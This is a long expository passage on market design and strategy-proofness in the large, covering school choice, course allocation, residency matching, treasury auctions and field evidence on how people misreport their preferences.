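In the two-school example, suppose everyone has a budget of 1 and values their first choice at 1 and their second at 0.6. In a large market, the clearing prices are 3.75 for a certain place at A and 2.25 for a certain place at B. A student who prefers B spends the whole budget on B and gets a 1/2.25 = 0.444 chance of a place. A student who prefers A gets the same value per unit of budget from either school, since 1/3.75 = 0.6/2.25 = 0.267. These students buy, on average, a 1/4 chance of A and a 1/36 chance of B, so total purchases exactly fill both schools.

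Here is what a student who prefers A can expect under different rules, when everyone else is honest.

| Rule | Value of an honest report | Value of claiming to prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Hylland-Zeckhauser | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Probabilistic serial or random priority | 0.300 | 0.200 |

Under the pseudo-market, a student who lies can only get a lottery that was already available to her. Under the probabilistic serial rule, A runs out at time 1/4 and B at time 1/3, so an honest student who prefers A has a 1/4 chance of A and a 1/12 chance of B. Random priority gives the same chances because, as Che and Kojima showed, the two rules coincide in large markets. Being SP-L does not show which of these rules is better. Students who prefer B have a 0.444 chance of a place there in the pseudo-market but only 1/3 under the other two.

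Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that the probabilistic serial rule is EF, and Nguyen and colleagues explain why by showing that it, too, is a market. Each agent draws a random budget between 0 and 1 and buys the best item they can afford. An item's price is the fraction of time remaining when it runs out. In the three-agent example, *a* runs out at time 1/2 and *b* at time 3/4, so *a* costs 1/2, *b* costs 1/4 and *c* is free. Agent 1, who wants *b* most, can afford it with probability 3/4, which is the share of *b* that she ate. No agent can envy another because they all draw their budgets from the same distribution and face the same prices.

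Competitive equilibrium with real goods passes for nearly the same reason, though a trader who owns little may well envy one who owns much. To avoid this, Azevedo and Budish compare people's trades instead of their final holdings, since everyone chooses from the same list of trades. A trade that would require goods a person does not own gives her a utility of minus infinity. In a double auction, everyone who trades does so at the same price, and anyone left out would either lose by trading at that price or be indifferent.

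### Whole timetables

The pseudo-market sells probabilities, but a student who needs five courses cares which combination she gets. If the office sells whole seats at equal budgets, it may find no prices that clear the market. If two students want the last seat in a seminar, then at any price either both can afford it or neither can.

A-CEEI, which Budish proposed in 2011, makes the budgets slightly unequal. Each student gets 1 unit of artificial currency plus a small amount that increases with her lottery number. The office finds prices that nearly clear the market when every student gets her favourite affordable timetable, and assigns those timetables. The "A" stands for "approximate", because demand for a few courses may slightly exceed or fall short of the seats.

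A student with a better lottery number can afford every timetable held by a student with a worse one, so she does not envy them. A-CEEI is therefore EF-TB, and hence SP-L. Unlike in the bidding-points auction, she does not have to decide how many points to put on each course, because the office buys her timetable after it knows the prices. In a finite market, she could still gain by misreporting her preferences to move the prices, and researchers have found such opportunities.

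The small differences in budgets can matter a lot when each student takes just one item. Nguyen and colleagues point out that A-CEEI is then the same as random priority. The budgets only set the order of the queue, even if they differ by just a thousandth. When students take several courses, the differences matter much less. Any envy a student has of another's timetable would disappear if one course were removed from it.

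Undergraduate courses often reserve seats for certain students, such as those majoring in the subject. *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (2026) reports that Kornbluth and Kushnir extended A-CEEI to this case in 2021 and kept its properties, except for differences caused by the priorities.

The *generalised* Hylland-Zeckhauser pseudo-market, from a 2013 paper by Budish and three co-authors, keeps the equal budgets but lets each student buy probabilities of getting several courses. In its simplest form, a timetable is worth the sum of the values of its courses, so a student's chances of getting each course determine how well off she is, and the rule is envy-free (EF).

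### Matching doctors and hospitals

Under *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to the next hospital on their lists. A hospital may drop a doctor it had kept if a better one applies later, and the process ends when there are no more rejections. The Boston rule is almost the same except that acceptances are permanent, which is why the choice of which hospital to list first is so risky under that rule but harmless under deferred acceptance.

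The resulting matching is always stable. Doctors can never gain by misreporting their preferences, but hospitals sometimes can. Suppose three hospitals have one post each. Ann ranks them 1, 2, 3; Ben ranks them 2, 1, 3; and Carla ranks them 1, 3, 2. Hospital 1 prefers Ben to Ann and Ann to Carla, and Hospital 2 prefers Ann to Ben.

If everyone is honest, Ann and Carla both apply to Hospital 1, which keeps Ann. Ben goes to Hospital 2 and Carla to Hospital 3. If Hospital 1 instead pretends to prefer Carla to Ann, it rejects Ann, who applies to Hospital 2 and displaces Ben. Ben then applies to Hospital 1, which drops Carla for him because he is its favourite doctor.

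The lie works because Ann's rejection sets off a chain of applications that leads back to Hospital 1. In a large market, such a chain can end in many other places. Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak analysed these chains directly in 2009. Azevedo and Budish instead classify rules using EF-TB, a condition met by any rule that always produces a stable matching and breaks ties by lottery.

Doctors see hospitals with the same traits as equally good, so only the lottery determines which one a doctor ranks higher. Suppose a hospital prefers the doctor at another hospital that has the same traits but a worse lottery number. Once the lottery has broken the tie, that doctor also prefers the first hospital, so the two would rather be matched with each other, which contradicts stability. In a stable match, therefore, no hospital envies another that has the same traits and a worse number.

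Some British regions used a *priority match* rule to place new doctors. The rule multiplies the doctor's rank on the hospital's list by the hospital's rank on the doctor's list, and matches the pairs with the lowest products first. If a hospital ranks a doctor fifth and she ranks the hospital second, their product is 10, but she can lower it to 5 by claiming that the hospital is her first choice.

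Azevedo and Budish prove that this rule is manipulable in the large by considering a market in which the hospitals regard all doctors as equally good. Every doctor then has rank 1 on every hospital's list, so the product of the two ranks is the rank that she gives the hospital. The rule therefore fills first choices, then second choices, and so on. This is the Boston rule, so a doctor has the same reason to list a less popular hospital first.

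### Why every voting rule passes

Every anonymous voting rule is EF because everyone gets the same outcome, so passing the test doesn't show that a voting rule is good. Majority voting and point-scoring systems pass, but so does the rule in the dinner example that picks the less popular date.

Rules for funding a public good, like the town's park, pass too, provided that everyone expects to pay the same in the limit.

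*Strict* SP-L also requires that each type have at least one lie that would still leave it worse off in the limit, which excludes both cases. All the SP-L rules in the table meet this stronger condition.

An SP-L rule is strictly SP-L if each type has some lie that changes its utility in the limit, since under SP-L the change can only be a loss. Azevedo and Budish call this the "my play matters" condition.

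The condition is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Suppose the dinner club also gives each member a free shirt in the colour they ask for. Lying about the colour gets a member the wrong shirt, so the combined rule is strictly SP-L, even though it still chooses the date in the same absurd way. Azevedo and Budish mention a stronger version that would require *every* lie to leave the liar worse off against some distribution. It would exclude the club's rule, because a member who lies only about the date loses nothing in the limit. They chose the weaker version because it is easier to check and already separates the usual market rules from voting.

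The test does not distinguish between voting rules, because the incentive to misreport disappears under all of them as the electorate grows. Gabriel Carroll (2013) instead compared them by how quickly it disappears.

### Newer rules

Researchers have since added to the list of SP-L rules, often by applying the theorem directly. Nguyen and colleagues did so for a mechanism they call CERI-S, in which each student has a random budget drawn from the same narrow range. The office finds one set of prices that balances *expected* demand with the number of seats. Each student's lottery consists of the best timetable she could buy at each possible budget. Since all students face the same prices and range of budgets, the rule is EF before anyone draws a budget.

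A-CEEI does not guarantee this, because it calculates new prices for each draw of the budgets. CERI-S, however, may exceed a course's capacity by up to the number of courses in the largest timetable, minus one. If students take five courses, a course may have at most four extra seats, whatever the size of the school.

In a *Fisher market*, people spend fixed budgets on items in limited supply, which the office can divide, or divide into probabilities. Peysakhovich and Kroer (2019), in *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, study such a market with equal budgets of artificial money, where a person's utility is the sum of her values for what she receives. They show that a new person with a budget of 1 can raise the price of an item by at most 1 divided by its supply. Everyone spends their whole budget, so the prices multiplied by the supplies add up to the total of all the budgets. The new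 person adds 1 to that total and lowers no price.

If supply grows in proportion to the number of people *n*, one person's influence on prices shrinks like 1/*n*, and so does the most she can gain by lying. This is faster than the square-root rate that holds for envy-free rules in general. The result also allows valuations anywhere within a range, whereas Azevedo and Budish's theorem requires a finite list of types.

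Peysakhovich and Kroer mainly study how to adjust the market so that it treats two groups, such as men and women, more equally. One adjustment raises the budgets in the worse-off group until both groups have the same average utility. The adjusted market is still SP-L, because in a large market one person's report has almost no effect on the size of the increase.

Their other adjustment is manipulable in the large. It alters the reported valuations until the two groups look statistically the same, then runs the market on the altered valuations. Suppose everyone values item A at 1 and members of one group tend to value item B more than members of the other. The office might treat a woman who values B at 1.2 as if she valued it at 0.8. If the two items cost the same, it then spends her entire budget on A, although she prefers B. She can correct for this by exaggerating how much she likes B,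 and she gains from doing so however large the market is.

A designer can also impose such constraints through taxes and subsidies on particular purchases. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* shows that the market stays SP-L as long as the group of buyers subject to the constraint grows with the market. If the group stayed small, each member could still noticeably influence its tax or subsidy.

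Course seats add a limit to the Fisher market, because nobody wants two seats in the same course. Kroer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Scalable Fair Division for 'At Most One' Preferences*, examine the rule that maximises the product of everyone's utilities. Without the limit, this rule gives the same result as the Fisher market and is envy-free. With the limit, both properties can fail. In their example, two people each value item 1 at 1, and there are two units, so they get one each. There is one unit of item 2, which the first person values at 1 and the second at 100. The rule gives the second person 99.5% of it, so the first person envies her.

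The envy fades if everyone has enough near-twins, meaning people with almost the same valuations. If a group of near-twins outnumbers the units of an item, at least one of them has not reached the limit, which is enough to make the prices work again for the whole group. Kroer and Peysakhovich prove that the rule is SP-L in large markets where people's valuations depend on a few underlying traits, as they do in many recommendation systems. Near-twins become common in such markets as the population grows.

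Selling probabilities is also a problem when people care about combinations, because the lotteries they buy may be impossible to carry out together. *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, 2026) gives an example in which two students share two dormitory rooms, A and B, over four years. One student has an even chance of spending all four years in A or all four in B. The other has an even chance of alternating A, B, A, B or B, A, B, A. Each room has one occupant per year on average, but every possible draw puts both students in the same room for two of the four years.

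The solution is a single lottery over complete, feasible allocations. The designer starts from a forecast of the mix of types and the supplies per person in a large market, and finds an efficient and envy-free allocation for that market. This allocation comes with a set of weights on the types' utilities. When the actual reports arrive, the mechanism maximises the weighted sum of utilities, keeping those weights fixed, and if several allocations tie, it picks the one closest to the forecast. The result is efficient for the reported preferences at any market size.

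The guarantee of honesty is stronger than SP-L in one respect. In a large enough market, honesty is nearly optimal against every list of reports close to the forecast, whereas SP-L requires this only on average over random lists. When each person receives one item and the reports match the forecast exactly, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks like 1/*n*. The guarantee is weaker in another respect, because it covers only reports near one distribution, while SP-L covers every full-support distribution. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the distribution in advance. A university that has assigned the same rooms for years may know it well enough, but one opening a new dormitory probably does not.

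## Do participants behave as the test predicts?

Azevedo and Budish argue that people also behave as their classification predicts. They cite studies in which participants misreported under rules that are manipulable in the large, which made outcomes less fair or less efficient. They know of no serious trouble in large markets under rules that are SP-L but not SP, such as the uniform-price auction and deferred acceptance. They conclude that in large markets a designer should care whether a rule is SP-L, and that exact strategy-proofness matters much less.

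Whether participants behave as the test predicts is hard to check because outsiders usually see only the preferences people report, not their true ones. Some researchers infer the true preferences by assuming people bid as profitably as they can. Others collect the true preferences separately, or look for reports that could not be in anyone's interest. The strength of a study's evidence depends a good deal on which method it used.

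### Bidding for government debt

*Bid shading* is the gap between what a unit is worth to a bidder and what she bids for it. Azevedo and Budish cite evidence of considerable shading in pay-as-bid auctions of government debt and negligible shading in uniform-price auctions with as few as 13 bidders.

Researchers estimate bidders' values in uniform-price auctions from their bids. Suppose a bidder wins 50 units, and asking for one more would raise the expected price by a cent. The extra unit then costs her its price plus 50 cents, because she pays the extra cent on all the others too. If she maximises her profit, she stops where the last unit is worth 50 cents more than the price she expects. Researchers can therefore work out her value if they can estimate the one-cent effect. They estimate it by repeatedly drawing rival bids at random from the auction data and calculating the clearing price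 each time.

*Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the U.S. Treasury Auction System* (Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang, 2017) applied this method to 975 uniform-price auctions in which the Treasury sold $27.3 trillion of debt between July 2009 and October 2013. The largest bidders were the 17 to 21 primary dealers, firms that the Treasury expects to bid in every auction. A typical dealer asked for 10% to 20% of an issue, while investors who bid through a dealer asked for 1% to 3%.

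The dealers shaded their bids more than anyone else. On notes, which in this sample ran from two to ten years, they shaded 13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than investors who bid through them, and 10 more after the researchers adjusted for bid size. With the same adjustment, the dealers asked for a yield only 4 basis points higher, meaning a slightly lower price, so they must have valued the notes about 6 basis points more than those investors did. On bills, which mature within a year, the difference in shading was about 3 basis points.

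The dealers' bid shading was more than negligible, although its total effect was small. Bidders together kept a surplus of about 3 basis points of the amount sold, and the misallocation of securities cost about 2 more. Even so, the dealers' share of the surplus was $6.3 billion.

SP-L does not predict that such dealers will bid honestly, because its model excludes bidders who always want a sizeable share of the supply. The prediction applies to small investors, who can act as price takers in Treasury auctions. They can order up to $5 million of a security without naming a price and pay whatever price the auction produces.

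Kastl (2011), in *Discrete Bids and Empirical Inference in Divisible Good Auctions*, estimated that uniform-price auctions of Czech treasury bills were almost fully efficient and left bidders with a surplus of at most 3 basis points of annual yield. He also showed that bidders may offer more than a unit is worth to them if they submit only a few price-quantity pairs.

Suppose a bidder values her first unit at $10 and her second at $6, and submits a single price for the quantity she wants. The clearing price will be $4 or $7 with equal probability, regardless of her bid. If she bids $8 for two units, she gains $8 at the lower price and $2 at the higher, an average of $5. If she bids $6 for two units, she wins only at the lower price and gains $4 on average. If she bids $10 for one unit, she gains $4.50 on average. So her best single bid overstates the value of the second unit, even though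 she cannot affect the price. The result that price takers bid honestly assumes that they can, and do, submit their whole demand schedule.

A larger problem with these estimates is that they assume bidders shade optimally, so they cannot show whether bidders do. Grace (2024), in *Competing models of the Bank of England's liquidity auctions*, tested that assumption on 24 uniform-price auctions between June 2010 and May 2012, with about eight bidders each. In these auctions, banks borrowed from the Bank of England for three or six months against two classes of collateral.

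Grace compared a model in which everyone bids their true value with one in which risk-neutral bidders shade their bids optimally. The number of rivals affects how much a strategic bidder should shade, but should not affect how much a loan is worth to the bidder. Grace calculated the values that would explain the bids under each model, then checked whether those values changed with the strength of competition. If they do, the model is probably wrong about how much bidders shade.

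For loans against less liquid collateral, the honest model fitted significantly better. For loans against highly liquid collateral, the test could not distinguish between the models, partly because 85% of the bids lay between 0 and 5 basis points. Grace claims that honesty describes the bidders better than the usual strategic model does, but does not claim to have confirmed that they were honest.

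An honest bidder gave up roughly 5% of her surplus by not working out a better bid. The bidders' total surplus in an average three-month auction was about £220,000, so if that share held throughout, shading their bids would have gained them around £11,000 in total. A bank could reasonably decide that this was not worth an analyst's time. Mild risk aversion would also explain the honesty, because a bank that shades its bid may lose a loan it wanted.

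These results support the view that people bid honestly under uniform pricing, but they don't fit well with the explanation based on market size. Eight bidders are not a large market, and the average bidder for the loans against liquid collateral asked for about 14% of the supply. Small stakes and the effort of calculation seem to explain the honest bidding here better than market size does.

### Is pay-as-bid a mistake?

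Economists have debated auction formats for electricity, emission permits and treasury securities, and Kang and Puller (2008) describe treasury auctions as the most controversial case. Milton Friedman objected to pay-as-bid auctions because bidders need expertise to take part. He thought this kept ordinary investors out and made it easier for dealers to collude.

The US Treasury used pay-as-bid auctions until 1998, when it adopted uniform pricing after testing it on two- and five-year notes. According to Hortaçsu and colleagues, the Treasury's own evaluation found no statistically significant difference in revenue, but uniform pricing spread the securities among more bidders and reduced the top dealers' share. They doubt the revenue comparison because its benchmark was prices from advance trading in the same securities, and that market may not be competitive either.

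Azevedo and Budish add that pay-as-bid auctions depressed the Treasury's revenue during the 1991 squeeze involving the firm Salomon Brothers. They also cite a comparison across countries in which uniform pricing is correlated with economic freedom and pay-as-bid with corruption. This comparison is weak support, since corrupt governments may differ from others in many ways that affect their choice of auction.

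Turkish treasury auctions provide a more direct test of whether shading does harm. *Mechanism Choice and Strategic Bidding in Divisible Good Auctions* (Hortacsu and McAdams, 2010) uses individual bids from these pay-as-bid auctions to set bounds on what the securities were worth to each bidder. It concludes that switching to a uniform-price or Vickrey auction would not significantly raise revenue and would increase the bidders' surplus by at most 0.02%. So the bidders did misreport, as the test predicts, but this did little harm.

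The earlier example with a clearing price of $6 suggests why. Skilled bidders in a large pay-as-bid auction all bid about $6, so the seller receives about $6 a unit under either rule.

Pycia and Woodward, in *Auctions of Homogeneous Goods*, argue for pay-as-bid. In their model, the auction has a single pure-strategy equilibrium, in which no bidder randomises. The seller does best by disclosing the supply and everything else she knows, and pay-as-bid then raises at least as much revenue as uniform pricing. It may also be better for welfare. Empirical comparisons have given mixed results. VoxEU's *Selling homogeneous goods*, a column on this research, explains that the two formats raise the same revenue if the seller designs each optimally.

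Pay-as-bid pricing can even be fairer than uniform pricing, in the sense that winners' gains are more equal. Suppose two winners value a unit at $10 and $8. At a uniform price of $6, they gain $4 and $2. If they instead bid $7 and $6.50 and pay their bids, they gain $3 and $1.50, so the gap narrows from $2 to $1.50. *Equitable Auctions* (2024) proves that, in the simplest case, pay-as-bid narrows such gaps as long as bids rise by no more than $2 for each extra dollar of value.

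Most of this case rests on equilibrium bidding, which assumes that bidders have shared knowledge and strategic skill. Treasury dealers probably come close to having both. Electricity markets use both formats, and *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025) notes that critics blame uniform pricing for price spikes, while pay-as-bid can favour firms that are better at predicting the market, a concern similar to Friedman's.

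### Parents and students

Parents choosing a school have much less practice than treasury dealers. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak, Alvin Roth and Tayfun Sönmez studied Boston's school match in 2006 and, as Azevedo and Budish report, found both strategic and naive families. Strategic families ranked a relatively unpopular school high to be sure of a place. Naive families put popular schools they had little chance of getting into at the top of their lists, and some got none of the schools they had asked for.

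The naive lists are informative even though nobody observed the families' true preferences, because a family that ranks a school second when first choices fill all its seats wastes that position, whatever its preferences. The study therefore shows that some families misreported and others lost out because they did not know they should misreport.

Budish and Cantillon had data on both the true preferences of Harvard Business School students and the rankings they submitted to the course draft. According to Azevedo and Budish's summary, students misreported strategically, and the outcome was worse for them overall than if everyone had been honest or everyone had misreported optimally. Some students clearly did not make the best reply to what the others were doing.

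The earlier four-course draft, with three equal groups of students and room for two groups in each course, shows how a lie that benefits each liar can hurt the students as a whole. Suppose every student whose true ranking is B, A, C, D claims to prefer A to B.

| True ranking | Courses if all are honest | Courses if the B, A, C, D students list A first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A and B | A and B for two thirds of them, B and C for the rest |
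| B, A, C, D | B and C | A and B for two thirds of them, B and C for the rest |
| A, C, D, B | A and C | A and C for two thirds of them, C and D for the rest |

Two thirds of the liars get their second choice instead of their third, and the other third lose nothing, so each of them has a good reason to lie. But a third of the students in each of the other groups get their third choice instead of their first. Measured in ranks, the other groups together lose twice as much as the liars gain.

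Azevedo and Budish also cite field and laboratory evidence from Krishna and Ünver (2008) that students misreport in bidding-points auctions and that this reduces welfare. Budish found that some students won none of the courses they bid for.

The evidence from labour markets is harder to interpret. Alvin Roth surveyed clearinghouses for new doctors and other workers, and found that variants of priority matching did badly while variants of deferred acceptance did well. Roth emphasised that priority matching can be unstable even if everyone is honest, while Azevedo and Budish emphasise that it is not SP-L. Since priority matching has both faults and deferred acceptance has neither, we cannot tell from this comparison which fault caused the failures.

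### What Wharton told its students

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School replaced a course-allocation rule that was manipulable in the large with Course Match, an SP-L rule based on A-CEEI. Azevedo and Budish report that the administrators had worried about how easy the old rule was to manipulate, but were not concerned that the new one was not exactly SP.

In a 2013 training manual, Wharton told students emphatically that thinking strategically would not help them. "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)," it explained. It advised them to treat the prices as given and to report their true preferences, so that Course Match could buy them the best timetable they could afford.

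This advice puts the price-taking argument in a form students can use. It slightly overstates the theory, since one student can sometimes move a price, but it is sound for a student who doesn't know the others' reports in detail.

We can't tell from the manual whether students followed the advice. If they did, they may have trusted the school without thinking about their incentives. That would be good enough for Wharton, but weak evidence that people work out for themselves when it is in their interest to report truthfully.

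Students who want to report their preferences honestly must also be able to describe them. Even 20 courses allow 15,504 possible five-course timetables, too many for anyone to rank. Budish and Judd Kessler examined this difficulty in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022).

### Lying when it cannot help

Some people misreport their preferences even under an SP rule, which gives them no incentive to. New doctors can never gain by misreporting in the American medical residency match, but Azevedo and Budish cite survey evidence collected by Alex Rees-Jones that some do, partly because they misunderstand how the match works.

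*Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment* gives more direct evidence from Israel, where graduate programmes in psychology adopted a variant of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some institutions offer places in the same programme both with and without funding. Hardly anyone would prefer the unfunded place, so an applicant who ranks it higher has almost certainly misreported. Some applicants did this even though the designers had aimed for a strategy-proof rule. They may have believed that asking for less would improve their chances, as it does in many job applications but not under this rule.

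According to Azevedo and Budish, laboratory experiments by Chen and Sönmez (2006) and Featherstone and Niederle (2011) found significantly less misreporting under SP rules than under easily manipulable ones. Li (2015) found even less when participants could easily see why a rule was strategy-proof. Li's result may be a problem for SP-L rules, because the reason to be honest under them is an argument about large numbers, which most people would find harder to follow than the queue in random priority.

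These experiments cannot settle whether SP or SP-L is the more useful distinction. They compare an SP rule with an easily manipulable one that is neither SP nor SP-L, so either distinction would predict the result. A more informative experiment would compare an SP rule with one that is only SP-L, using the same participants and goods. The residency match offers a similar comparison, since hospitals can sometimes gain by lying and doctors cannot, but the misreporting that Azevedo and Budish cite there is by doctors.

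### Which cases get studied

Researchers often studied a rule because people had complained about it, a scandal had drawn attention to it, or someone was considering a replacement, so these markets are not a random sample. Economists look for people exploiting rules with known weaknesses. Misreporting under an SP-L rule usually gains a participant little, and an outsider is much less likely to notice it.

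The evidence is also thinner for the rules that pass the test. Azevedo and Budish list eight SP-L rules, but their review of behaviour in practice covers only two, the uniform-price auction and deferred acceptance. Misreporting cannot be observed in practice under a rule that no large market uses. Among the rules that fail, the review has no separate evidence on the adaptive Boston rule.

The same few people also appear in several roles. Budish, for example, co-wrote the Harvard study, devised the rule on which Wharton's replacement is based, and co-wrote the paper that classifies the rules. This is no reason to distrust the Harvard data, which are the best evidence on misreporting because they include students' true preferences. But we won't know how much students misreport under A-CEEI until someone collects the same kind of data from a school that uses it.

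## What is gained and lost by giving up exact strategy-proofness?

A designer could choose a stricter or a looser requirement than SP-L. Exact strategy-proofness (SP) would remove even the small gains from lying that SP-L allows. A rule that works only in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, where everyone knows the distribution of types and plays skilfully, might reach results that no SP-L rule can. Azevedo and Budish argue that in a large market, requiring SP often sacrifices a lot, while settling for Bayes-Nash equilibrium gains almost nothing over SP-L. Exchange economies are a good place to check how much SP sacrifices, because economists know fairly exactly what it allows there.

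### A price set before anyone reports

In the apple village, the office could remove a grower's reason to understate her supply by fixing the price in advance, say at $3 a kilo. The two growers then want to sell 11 kilos each, but shoppers want only 18 in total, so the office lets each grower sell nine. Nobody gains by lying. A grower who claims she wants to sell 100 kilos still sells nine, and one who asks to sell fewer than nine sells less than she would like.

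The rule keeps reports honest but prevents some worthwhile trades. When each grower has sold nine kilos, she values the next one at about $1 and a shopper values it at almost $3. A price between the two would suit both, but the rule has no such price. The missing trades are worth a total of $2. A hundred copies of the village would lose $200, so the loss per village stays the same at every market size. A price of $2 would avoid the loss, but the office could find it only by luck or by using the reports, which would again give people a reason to misreport.

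Jackson and Barbera showed that exact SP greatly limits how a trading rule can respond to people's preferences. In Córdoba and Hammond's statement, their theorem covers SP rules that balance purchases with sales, leave nobody worse off than without trade, and are anonymous and *non-bossy*. Non-bossy means that nobody can change another person's allocation without changing their own. Such a rule may include several fixed trading proportions, but its choice among them can depend only on whether people want to buy or sell at each one, not on how much. If amounts counted, a trader could influence the choice by exaggerating or hiding her demand.

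*Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* (Tierney, 2021) studies trade in two goods and requires that participants be able to send all the necessary information in a message of limited length. The rules that also satisfy strategy-proofness, anonymity, continuity and a weaker form of non-bossiness again resemble trade at fixed proportions. So the rigidity does not depend on the exact form of the non-bossiness condition.

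### Someone has to absorb the difference

Córdoba and Hammond get close to competitive equilibrium by giving up anonymity and non-bossiness. Their rule is not anonymous because it sets one trader aside to absorb any mismatch between purchases and sales. It is bossy because each half of the traders determines the other half's prices, so a grower who misstates her supply changes the prices in the other half but not in her own.

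The set-aside trader may be unwilling or even unable to take what is left over. Córdoba and Hammond compare three ways of handling this problem.

| If the leftover trade would harm the set-aside trader | What always holds | What may occasionally fail |
|---|---|---|
| The office cancels all trade | Purchases equal sales, and nobody loses from taking part | Strategy-proofness |
| Only the set-aside trader withdraws | SP, and nobody loses from taking part | Purchases equal sales |
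| The set-aside trader must accept anyway | SP, and purchases equal sales | The set-aside trader's protection from loss |

The mechanisms in the two lower rows are exactly strategy-proof at every market size. For nearly all well-behaved distributions of types, the probability of failure in each row with *n* other traders is at most a constant times *n*^(−1/2) · (ln *n*)^(−3/2).

Each version still has a weakness. When the set-aside trader can withdraw, people who foresee even a small chance of a mismatch may consider who will go short, and honesty might then no longer be best for them. When the trader cannot withdraw, the trader may have to supply goods they don't have. The version that cancels all trade always produces a workable allocation, but a trader whose large order would cause the cancellation could gain by asking for less. Córdoba and Hammond prefer this version because it is the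 least likely to break down.

Together, the fee on trades and a slight adjustment of prices usually make the traders as a group leave a surplus of every good. These corrections must shrink toward zero as the market grows, or the outcome would never become competitive. Their size is proportional to *n*^(ρ−1/2), where *n* is the number of traders and the designer picks ρ between 0 and 1/2. With 10,000 traders, the corrections fall to about 2.5% of their starting size if ρ is 0.1, but only to about 40% if ρ is 0.4. Larger corrections protect the set-aside trader better but keep everyone else further from the competitive allocation.

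Córdoba and Hammond conjecture that, for general preferences, no strategy-proof rule can approach competitive equilibrium while always balancing purchases with sales and leaving nobody worse off.

A simpler idea is to charge each person the price that would clear the market without them. Córdoba and Hammond mention that economists call it a "folk" mechanism because many people have suggested it and nobody seems to know who was first. It is exactly SP because nobody's report affects their own price. But people trade at slightly different prices, and the total amount bought doesn't equal the total amount sold.

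The apple village shows how large the mismatch is. Suppose each village has eight shoppers, who each buy 3 − *p*/4 kilos at a price of *p* dollars. With 100 villages, the market would clear at about $2.03 without one grower and at $1.99 without one shopper. The growers sell about four kilos more than the shoppers buy, and the office pays out about $70 more than it takes in. The shortfall is $73 with ten villages, so going from ten villages to 100 hardly changes the total but cuts the shortfall per village from $7.30 to 70 cents.

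*Simple strategy-proof approximately Walrasian mechanisms* (Kovalenkov, 2002) gives exactly strategy-proof rules whose outcomes approach competitive ones in nearly all large economies. According to Córdoba and Hammond, one such rule takes a small fixed amount of goods from everyone, uses them to cover any gap between supply and demand, and throws away the rest. A few people may end up slightly worse off than if they had not taken part. The rule also requires everyone to own at least some minimum amount of each good.

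*Robust Mechanism Design of Exchange* (Andreyanov and Sadzik, 2016) describes trading rules that make honesty optimal after the fact, leave no trader worse off and never run a deficit, even when one trader's information affects what the goods are worth to another. The efficiency loss under these rules is proportional to a single trader's effect on the competitive price, and any rule with a smaller loss must violate one of the other conditions. The loss therefore shrinks with that effect, at the same rate at which ordinary competitive pricing becomes hard to manipulate.

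So exact SP is possible in a large exchange economy, and rules that achieve it can come close to efficiency. It still doesn't seem worthwhile in the apple market. With 100 villages and ordinary market-clearing prices, a grower can gain at most about three hundredths of a cent by lying. Removing that incentive with the folk mechanism requires an extra 70 cents per village. Exact SP is worth more when a few traders are large enough to gain something by lying, but then the mismatch is larger too.

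### Letting the office play the equilibrium

Azevedo and Budish's Theorem 2 implies that, in a large market, an SP-L rule can usually produce the same results as a rule that meets only the looser standard of Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The looser standard lets a designer use pay-as-bid auctions or the Boston rule, and economists have found attractive equilibria of both.

The theorem starts from a *social choice function*, which assigns an outcome to every combination of preferences and beliefs. Beliefs must be included because equilibrium behaviour, such as bid shading in a pay-as-bid auction, depends on them. The theorem considers only beliefs in which everyone knows that types are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution with full support.

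A social choice function is *limit Bayes-Nash implementable* if some rule produces it in an equilibrium where, in a large enough market, nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Theorem 2 states that an SP-L rule approximately implements any such function that is also continuous, which roughly means that small changes in beliefs change the outcome only slightly. For any ε and any full-support distribution, the lottery that each type faces differs from the intended one by less than ε in any large enough market.

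The proof constructs the SP-L rule. Everyone reports their type, and the office counts the reports. Let *e* be the share of each type in that count, and let σ(*t*, *e*) be what a person of type *t* does in the equilibrium of the original rule when everyone believes that types are draws from *e*. The new rule is

Ψₙ(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = Φₙ(σ(*t*₁, *e*), …, σ(*t*ₙ, *e*)),

where Φₙ is the original rule. In other words, the office acts as a proxy for each participant. It infers the distribution from the reports and then plays the equilibrium strategy for everyone.

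When everyone is honest, the law of large numbers brings *e* close to the true distribution. Because the function is continuous, the equilibrium for *e* gives almost the same outcome as the equilibrium for the true distribution.

The proof that the rule is SP-L does not require the inferred distribution to be the true one. Suppose the others' reports, honest or not, are drawn from any full-support distribution *m*. In a large market, the distribution of reports is close to *m*, and the proxies play the equilibrium for *m*. A participant therefore faces the same actions as she would if *m* were the true distribution and everyone knew it. The equilibrium action for her type is then nearly her best reply, and her proxy takes that action if she reports honestly. If she lies, it takes another type's action, which cannot be much better for her.

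This argument assumes that people care only about their own outcome. If the bidders for an oil field each knew something about how much oil it held, a bidder would also care whether the others reported truthfully, because false reports would mislead her about the field's value.

The *revelation principle*, which Roger Myerson set out in 1979, also has an office play the equilibrium on people's behalf. But there the designer and the participants all know the distribution beforehand, and the office always plays the equilibrium for that distribution. Honesty is then a best reply only if the distribution is correct and the others are honest. The proxy in Theorem 2 uses no advance forecast and adjusts everyone's play to the reports it receives.

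When demand turned out weak, the $10 bidder overpaid because the auctioneer had shaded everyone's bids according to his own forecast. A proxy would instead calculate the equilibrium bid from the values bidders reported. If that bid was $3, the $10 bidder would pay $3 and have no reason to shade her report.

The proxy also reproduces the equilibrium's faults. When everyone who values a unit at $6 or more bids $6, the $10 bidder gets fewer units than she wants, while some units go to people who value them at only $6. An ordinary uniform-price auction would have filled her whole order at the same price. Theorem 2 shows that an SP-L rule can match an equilibrium outcome, but a designer still has to choose a good outcome to match.

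### A one-round Boston rule

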